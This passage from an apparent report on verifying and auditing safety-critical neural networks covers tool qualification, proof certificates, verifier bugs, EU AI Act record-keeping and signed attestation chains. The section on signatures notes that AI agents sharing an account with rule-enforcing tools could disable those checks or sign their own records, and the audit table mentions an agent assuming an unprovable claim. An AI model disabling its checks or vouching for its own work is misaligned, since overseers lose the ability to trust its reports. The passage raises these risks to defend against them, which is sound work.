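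The translation from Lustre into logic still needs to be checked. To avoid having to prove Kind 2's translator correct, Mebsout and Tinelli compared it with the one in JKind, a separate model checker from Rockwell Collins. Kind 2 builds a combined system that feeds the same inputs to both translations, and proves that they always agree on whether the claim holds. This comparison can't reveal an error in interpreting Lustre that both translators share. JKind's developers wrote it in a different programming language from Kind 2's, but they took inspiration from Kind 2's predecessor.

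### How the two routes compare

Mebsout and Tinelli tested the certificates on problems that Kind 2 could solve within five minutes. The table compares qualifying Kind 2 with qualifying the checker.

| | Qualify Kind 2 | Qualify the proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| Software to qualify | The model checker and the solvers it relies on | The LFSC checker and its proof rules |
| Extra computing per claim | None | Total time up to about ten times that of the original proof |
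| Claims covered | All that Kind 2 can prove | About 80%, or 60% if the translation is included |
| After a change to Kind 2 | Assess the change and perhaps requalify | Keep the same checker |

A manufacturer would need another way to establish the missing 20% to 40% of claims. If that meant qualifying Kind 2 after all, the certificates would save little paperwork. Most of the failures came from gaps in CVC4's ability to write proofs.

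Some of the successful proofs may also have had gaps. Where CVC4 couldn't justify a step, it could use a rule called trust_f, which derives any formula. The checker accepts this rule, so a manufacturer would have to search each proof for it and reject those that use it. Mebsout and Tinelli described the rule as temporary.

They expected certificates to reduce the cost of qualification. The saving is probably largest at TQL 4, where the developers of a complicated tool have to document how they built it. At TQL 5, the manufacturer can treat Kind 2 as a black box, so its size matters less. The better argument for certificates is that they provide evidence about each answer, whereas qualification provides evidence about the tool in general.

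### Which tools in a neural-network chain would need qualification

The same reasoning applies to a chain like the one in the steering proof. The table covers the case where the manufacturer relies on the proof and doesn't repeat any tool's work by other means.

| Tool | Possible error | Verdict without a certificate | Verdict with a checked certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training software | Produces a bad network | Not needed, since later steps verify the network | Not needed |
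| Program that writes the verifier's queries | Asks the wrong question | Qualify | Qualify |
| Network verifier | Misses a counterexample | Qualify | Not needed |
| Certificate checker | Accepts an invalid certificate | Not used | Qualify |
| Theorem prover | Accepts a false proof | Qualify | Qualify |
| Program that converts the network into aircraft code | Changes the network | Qualify, unless engineers verify the code | Qualify, unless engineers verify the code |

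With a certificate, the small proof checker has to be qualified instead of the large program that produced the proof. A checker with its own correctness proof, like the one in Imandra, would be a good candidate, but the program that writes the queries would still have to be qualified.

For level A software, the program that converts the network would need TQL 1, while the verifier would need only TQL 4 or 5. This difference is harder to defend for neural networks than for ordinary software, because fewer of the other checks work, so later checks are less likely to catch an error the verifier misses. Cofer (2023) points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that tests can easily exercise 100% of a network's structure without revealing unintended behaviour. Engineers also can't trace an individual weight back to a requirement.

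A manufacturer might hope to avoid qualification by running two different verifiers. Pothon notes that DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an alternative way to qualify a tool but doesn't define what using them achieves. Authorities may therefore differ on whether a second verifier removes the need for qualification. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which would have looked like a suitable pair, both used the library that had the pooling bug.

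Counterexamples don't need to come from a qualified tool. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network using Marabou, which found a case in which the aircraft fails to turn away from oncoming traffic at the minimum distance. An engineer can confirm this failure by running the network. But engineers have to rely on Marabou for its other finding, that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away.

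### What EASA and Collins Aerospace verified

In an April 2023 report, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, studied how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning. Their example was a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so a mistake wouldn't directly affect the controls in flight.

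In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) checked properties including stability and monotonicity. Stability means that a small change in the sensor data changes the estimate only slightly. Monotonicity concerns how the estimate responds to a steadily worsening sign of wear. The team combined a neural-network verifier with abstract interpretation and a search for counterexamples in simulation.

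The requirements apply to every input the network might receive, but Kirov and colleagues verified them only around the points in their test data. As an invented example, suppose a network has ten inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, and a verifier proves a property in a box of width 0.1 around each of 1,000 test points. Each box fills 0.1¹⁰ of the full range, so together they fill at most one ten-millionth of it. Real sensor data also occupies only a small part of the full range, so the true gap may be much smaller. The team left for future work the question of how well the local results represent the global requirement.

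Specifying which inputs can really occur is a separate problem. Liu explains in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that engineers usually take the range of each input separately. For altitude and air pressure, those ranges would allow sea-level pressure at 10,000 metres, where a counterexample is useless for certification. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point. Existing verifiers can handle such regions. The hull makes verification easier, but if the training data lacks a rare but possible condition, the proof may not cover it.

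EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour under the agency's guidance. It also says the tools must scale better before they can handle models with very many inputs. It doesn't recommend any particular tool.

Cofer made a similar distinction between simple and complex networks. He thought a network with a few well-defined sensor inputs could qualify for use even at level A if formal proofs, other mathematical arguments or extremely dense tests excluded unintended behaviour. Networks that process camera images couldn't yet meet that standard.

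### The machine-learning standard in late 2026

As of autumn 2026, aviation has no finished standard for machine learning. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing one together under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI built into aircraft and ground equipment.

The public could comment on a draft of the standard in August and September 2025, and EUROCAE aimed to publish the final version by the end of that year. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new publication target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

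The title has also become more modest, changing from a "process standard" for products "implementing AI" to "development and assurance considerations" for systems that use machine learning. SAE's version has changed from an aerospace standard (AS6983) to a recommended practice (ARP6983).

Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft shows where verification tools would fit. After training, developers must show that the network generalises to new inputs, is stable, and behaves well near the limits of its operating conditions. They then implement it by conventional methods and show that the version on the aircraft's hardware keeps the trained network's properties. This step would also have to account for rounding. The outline does not specify which verifier to use, so DO-330 would presumably still govern the choice of tools.

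EASA is also still developing its guidance. It has released a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper for comment. The agency says this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during operation. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

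### Process evidence and soundness bugs

Critics can object that qualification mostly produces evidence about process, such as plans, requirements and test records, and that a verifier could have all of these in order and still have a soundness bug. The history of neural network verifiers supports this objection. In 2023, Cofer listed α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NNV among the suitable tools, and all three have since turned out to give false "verified" answers.

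Ordinary tests are a weak defence against rare bugs. If a verifier is wrong on one query in 1,000, the chance that it passes 500 randomly chosen tests is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

And if the bug affects only a type of layer that the tests don't include, the verifier will pass however many there are.

Defenders of qualification can reply that it approves a tool only for a stated use. A manufacturer whose network contains average pooling should list that layer among its requirements for the tool and test it with different window widths and strides. Such a test could well have exposed the pooling bug if someone had thought to vary the width and stride separately.

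Tool makers can also supply more than process evidence. Kaestner and Ferdinand, who work for a company that sells static analysers, describe an argument that starts with a proof that the analysis is mathematically sound. The developers then generate the analyser automatically from the mathematical specification, which leaves fewer chances for programming mistakes. Tests in the customer's setup and records of the tool's development complete the argument. This argument works well for analysers built that way, but most network verifiers are hand-written research programs.

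Certificates answer the objection more directly, because a false verdict from the verifier fails the check even if nobody knew about the bug. The checker can have bugs too, as drat-trim's misreading of leading zeros showed, but it is much easier to test. Engineers can change one number in a valid certificate so that the argument no longer works, and confirm that the checker rejects it. Testing a verifier equally well takes specially built networks like those in SoundnessBench.

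## What an audit trail for AI should contain

Aviation rules require manufacturers to justify their trust in the tools used to produce their safety evidence. The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of products and requires extensive records of each high-risk AI system, but it has no comparable rules for the programs used to verify those systems.

### What the EU requires, and from when

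The Act's record-keeping rules apply to two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and covers AI used as a safety component in the products they regulate. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, partly because the technical standards on how to comply were late. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

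Four articles contain the main duties:

- Article 11 requires the provider, usually the developer, to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* summarises it.
- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*.
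- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the text.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* says the documentation must include the system's purpose, design assumptions, software versions, hardware, training data and testing procedures, along with test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to provide.

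Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), logs must help people recognise risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. A system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, must log when each use began and ended, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. These logs cover a system in operation, so they wouldn't contain a proof that engineers completed before it went on sale.

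Cars and aircraft fall outside these articles, but regulators have to take the Act's technical requirements into account when they write rules for those industries. A network that doses vancomycin would probably count as part of a medical device and come under the August 2028 date.

### Outside auditors in the United States

Six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

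The promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The commitments Stan lists also don't specify which records an auditor should receive. The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers over the systems it supervises directly. It can order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, and can appoint auditors itself.

### What the rules leave out

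A provider that used a neural-network verifier could presumably describe the run under "validation and testing procedures". A signed and dated page reading "Marabou: property verified" might be enough. Annex IV doesn't require the verifier's version or settings, the query it was given, or a certificate. It does require the versions of "relevant software", but in a passage about the AI system itself. The delayed standards may fill this gap.

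Once the postponed rules apply, the Act will also require a written agreement between a provider and anyone who supplies tools for a high-risk system. Under the July amendment, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. It's unclear whether a verifier counts as such a tool. Even if it does, the rule exempts free and open-source tools such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN, so their developers would have no duty under this rule to warn a manufacturer about a soundness bug.

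### A record for the steering network

To illustrate a fuller record, suppose a manufacturer wants to put the network from the steering proof in a car, using the version that rescales its sensor readings. The record covers one claim about this one network. The entries below combine facts from the published proof with invented details about the car.

| Field | Entry for the steering network | Failure it would expose |
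|---|---|---|
| Claim and specification | −1.25 < N(x, y) + 2x − y < 1.25, with the full specification file | Someone weakens a theorem but keeps its name |
| Hashes | Trained weights, exported ONNX file, rescaling code | The car runs a retrained or quantised network |
| Units and input region | Metres from the centre line, both readings from −3.25 to 3.25, rescaling by (r + 4)/8 | The verifier checks the metre property on rescaled inputs |
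| Tools | Versions of Vehicle, Marabou and every library they load, with all settings, tolerances and time limits | A library has a fault like the pooling bug |
| Query as sent | Both query files, complete | The solver answers a different question, as Sundance did |
| All verdicts | Every run, including "unknown", timeouts and crashes | Someone keeps only the favourable results |
| Certificate | None for this network (otherwise the file, the checker and its version) | The solver is wrong, as cvc5 was about bits |
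| Deployment arithmetic | Exact numbers in the proof, 32-bit numbers in the car, no fixed order of additions | Rounding changes the network's behaviour |
| Correspondence | Why Marabou's queries and Agda's assumption mean the same thing, and who reviewed this | 2 − 3 is 0 in one tool and −1 in another |
| Unchecked assumptions | Marabou's verdict, Vehicle's export to Agda, the sensor's accuracy, the model of the car | An AI agent assumes a claim that it can't prove |
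| Signature and date | The responsible engineer's signature, with the dates of the runs and the review | Someone edits the record afterwards |

The three hashes are separate because each file can change without the others. Suppose the car's software rescales readings with (r + 5)/10 instead of (r + 4)/8. A reading of r metres then reaches the network as the value that should stand for 0.8r, so the car seems closer to the centre line than it is. With the simple controller y − 2x, the expression that has to stay below 1.25 becomes

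(0.8y − 1.6x) + 2x − y = 0.4x − 0.2y

which reaches 1.95 at x = 3.25 and y = −3.25. The weights and the exported network would be exactly the ones that Marabou verified. Only the hash of the rescaling code would reveal the problem, and only if somebody compared it with the code in the car.

The entry for units should also state which side of the centre line counts as positive. If the sensor and the network use opposite conventions, the controller will steer the car towards the edge. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the description of every interface include its coordinate system and units, where the data came from and how uncertain it is. They also recommend giving these descriptions version numbers and updating them along with the model.

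An engineer who gets "unknown" will usually change the settings and try again. That's legitimate with a sound verifier, but it increases the risk from an unsound one. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 1% chance of wrongly returning "verified", the chance of at least one false "verified" would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If a check passes on the 20th attempt, a record of that attempt alone would look the same as a record of a first-time success. The audit trail's entry for verdicts therefore has to include the 19 earlier attempts.

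The table's entry for arithmetic shows a gap. The manufacturer could close it by verifying a stricter limit, such as 1.24, and proving separately that rounding never moves the result by more than 0.01. The record would then contain both proofs.

The list of unchecked assumptions is a trust manifest for a single claim. The manufacturer could store the whole record as a claim on the Evidential Tool Bus, which already identifies files by their hashes.

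### Finding the claims that a new bug affects

When developers announce a soundness bug, the manufacturer has to find out which of its claims depend on the faulty code. The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, which affected only layers whose window width and stride differed, makes a good test case. Suppose the manufacturer uses a camera as the position sensor and holds records for five claims, none with a certificate. The search would go as follows:

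1. Find every claim that relies on a "verified" from a tool that loaded a faulty version of auto_LiRPA.
2. Set aside those whose network has no average pooling, or has equal width and stride in every pooling layer.
3. Mark the rest for rechecking.
4. Suspend every claim that relies on a marked one.

| Claim | Tools in the record | Pooling width and stride | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The steering network has its property | Marabou | No pooling | Stands |
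| B. The camera's position error stays below 0.25 metres in a stated region | α,β-CROWN with auto_LiRPA | 3 and 1 | Recheck |
| C. Small changes to an image don't affect the obstacle detector | α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both with auto_LiRPA | 3 and 2 | Recheck |
| D. Small changes to an image don't affect the sign reader | NeuralSAT with auto_LiRPA | 2 and 2 | Stands |
| E. The car never leaves the road | Agda, relying on claims A and B | Not applicable | Suspend |

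The steering network has no pooling layer, but the bug still affects the theorem about the car, because that theorem assumes an accurate sensor and the evidence for the sensor came from the faulty library. A search for Agda or Marabou would have missed this. Two verifiers agreed on claim C, but the record shows that both used the faulty library, so the claim is still in doubt.

Rechecking can end in three ways. If the repaired tool returns "verified", a new record replaces the old one and claim E can stand again. If it finds a counterexample, the manufacturer may have to recall cars. If it runs out of time, claim B no longer has a proof, though nobody has shown it to be false. The old record should stay on file in every case, since it shows what the manufacturer knew when it sold the car.

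A checked certificate would have made most of this unnecessary. The certificate would need rechecking, with a repaired checker, only if the original checker had a bug.

When nobody has confirmed the cause of a bug, as with the false verdicts of the 2023 version of Marabou, a manufacturer shouldn't clear a claim based on a suspected cause. It would have to recheck every "verified" result from that version. This is easy for the steering network, since the original run took about 20 seconds. The manufacturer should also recheck any claim whose record is incomplete, such as one that doesn't state the stride.

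The record should contain the complete query, because a hash of it can't be searched for the inputs that trigger a bug. For example, drat-trim misread numbers that begin with a zero. A company that kept its formulas could search them for such numbers. With only hashes, it would have to recheck everything that drat-trim had accepted. Z3's error about finite sets would require a similar search.

These searches may happen years after the proof, since some of Z3's bugs went unnoticed for more than six years. The ten-year retention period in Article 18 would cover such a delay if the query files are part of the documentation, but the six-month period in Article 19 would be too short.

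### What a signature proves

Software companies already sign statements, called supply-chain attestations, about how they produced a program. In the widely used in-toto format, an attestation contains a hash that identifies a file, a statement of a declared type about the file, and a signature. SLSA is a set of security levels that define how far others can rely on such statements about how a program was built. At the first build level, a description of the build exists. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs the description. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps.

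The steering network could have a chain of four attestations:

1. The training service signs that it produced these weights.
2. The export service signs that it turned these weights into this ONNX file.
3. The verification service signs that this version of Marabou returned "verified" for these queries about this ONNX file.
4. The build service signs that it turned this ONNX file into this program for the car.

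Each statement refers to its files by hash, so replacing a file breaks the chain. If someone retrains the network after step 3, the file in step 4 no longer matches the one Marabou checked. The car can block installation of any program that lacks a complete chain. Vehicle protects only the file on the developer's disk, and this check would extend that protection to the car.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed that exact record, but not that the record is true. α,β-CROWN's false verdicts on the pooling networks could have carried valid signatures. A signature also doesn't prove the date, because a company can backdate its own records. To prove the date, an outside service has to add its own signed timestamp or enter the record in a public log that nobody can rewrite.

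Who can use the signing key also matters. Philipp acknowledges that the tools enforcing the project's rules ran under the same operating-system account as the AI agents, so an agent could have disabled them deliberately. An agent that could reach a signing key in that account could sign its own record. The third SLSA level addresses this weakness for builds, and verification runs also need the key kept separate from the agents.

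Philipp's project doesn't count evidence that an agent produces about its own work. Before the work is accepted, a separate agent reruns all the checks from a clean start and compares the resulting programs bit for bit with the originals. The signature on a verification record should likewise come from whoever repeated the run. A manufacturer's signature on its own result shows who is responsible for the claim but adds little evidence that it is true.

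### Records for tests and human judgement

Most evidence about large language models comes from tests, which can use the same record with three changes. The record needs to describe the population from which the testers drew their questions, in place of the input region. The hash has to cover the model's instructions and settings as well as its weights, because all three affect its answers. The record also needs the full transcripts and scoring rules in place of a certificate, so that someone else can rescore the answers.

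The entry for all verdicts matters even more when the evidence is statistical. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives a standard rule that if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 trials the limit is 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the developer actually ran 303 trials and discarded three failures as invalid, the limit rises to about 2.5% once those failures are included, which only a record of the discarded runs would show. The rule also requires that the trials resemble real use and that nobody changes the model afterwards.

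Proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover different parts of such a record. In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP set a long-term goal of having a proof accompany every "verified" result, which would fill the certificate entry for small networks. TAO, the 2025 protocol that accepts results within a set tolerance, checks whether a computation was carried out correctly. It could help show that a logged answer came from the model named in the log, but not that the answer was safe.

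Tan's framework is broader and covers work that no tool can check. It divides an engineering project into units and gives each one a record. The record contains the requirement, an approved formal version of it if there is one, the rule for accepting the result, the evidence needed, and what happens if the evidence falls short. The rule can be an exact check, a statistical test or the decision of an authorised person. Tan doesn't rank these on one scale, because they give different kinds of guarantee. Tan treats approval of a formal version as a recorded decision, not as proof that the version captures the requirement.

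Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI model wrote a program that generates the part's geometry, and the program passed all 23 exact checks at the first attempt. The results of the stress calculations, which divide the part into small pieces, looked favourable, but there wasn't enough evidence that smaller pieces would give the same answer. The rules fixed in advance didn't allow a pass, so the question went to an engineer. This is one demonstration by the framework's own author, who doesn't claim that the part is safe.

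*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that when people and AI systems work together in high-risk settings, ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to satisfy Article 12. Many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible, or from human oversight that exists only on paper. The paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction between people and the AI system. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* instead interprets the same article in terms of logged model outputs, versioned data and a unique number for each training run. These records help engineers trace a bad answer back to its training data, but they don't help identify a reviewer who approved the answer without reading it.

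An auditor would need both Tan's record, which fixes the rules before the work starts, and an interaction record, which shows whether people followed them. Tan also cites research in which explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, correct or not. The record should therefore state whether the reviewer reached a view before seeing the model's answer.

A second model used as a reviewer may make the same mistakes as the first. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which Tan cites, found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, including between accurate models from different companies. If a record includes agreement between models as evidence, it should at least name the models and show how often they were wrong together on questions with known answers.

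Bloomfield and Rushby, whose 2025 work is the closest predecessor to Tan's, suggest a way to limit how much depends on such records. Where engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, they can put a strongly assured guard around it. The guard would then need the full record described above, while the large model would need only the record of tests and judgements.

### Cost, secrecy and weak arguments

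Certificates for small networks cost little to store. A thousand certificates of 5 megabytes each take up 5 gigabytes, and the Imandra checker would need roughly seven hours to check them all, at about 25 seconds each. Some SAT proofs take up gigabytes each, but even those cost little to keep. A company could save space by deleting the certificates and keeping the queries, but rerunning the queries later might time out.

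People's time is likely to cost more, particularly for the correspondence entry, which has to be written by someone who understands both tools. Software can fill in hashes, versions and verdicts. Small companies could reasonably start with those entries, which allow a basic search after a bug is found.

A hash in the audit trail lets a company commit to a set of weights while keeping them confidential, but it doesn't hide short or predictable text. If the secret is a limit between 1.00 and 2.00, given to two decimal places, an outsider can hash all 101 possible values and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string before hashing, but it has to keep the string so the auditor can check the hash.

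The query and the certificate can't be public if the weights are secret, because a Marabou query contains the weights as coefficients. An auditor would have to check them under a confidentiality agreement. In principle, the company could instead publish a zero-knowledge proof that the checker accepted the certificate. That would add another compiler to the trusted base, and compilers for such proofs have had bugs that let false statements pass verification. The list of timeouts is also sensitive, because an attacker could use it to see where a counterexample may still exist.

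A complete record can also make a weak argument look strong. Every entry in the steering record could be complete and every signature valid, and the car would still leave the road at the first bend, because the theorem assumes a straight road. The record lists this assumption, but a reader who sees eleven completed fields may not consider what it excludes. A company under pressure to comply could even choose a narrower claim because it is easier to document.

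The record can include attempts to refute the claim, although better forms won't solve this problem. In Philipp's project, such attempts exposed errors that the tests had missed. A useful entry would state who tried to refute the claim, how long they had, what they found and what changed because of it. The entry for the steering network should list the bend in the road as the first objection.
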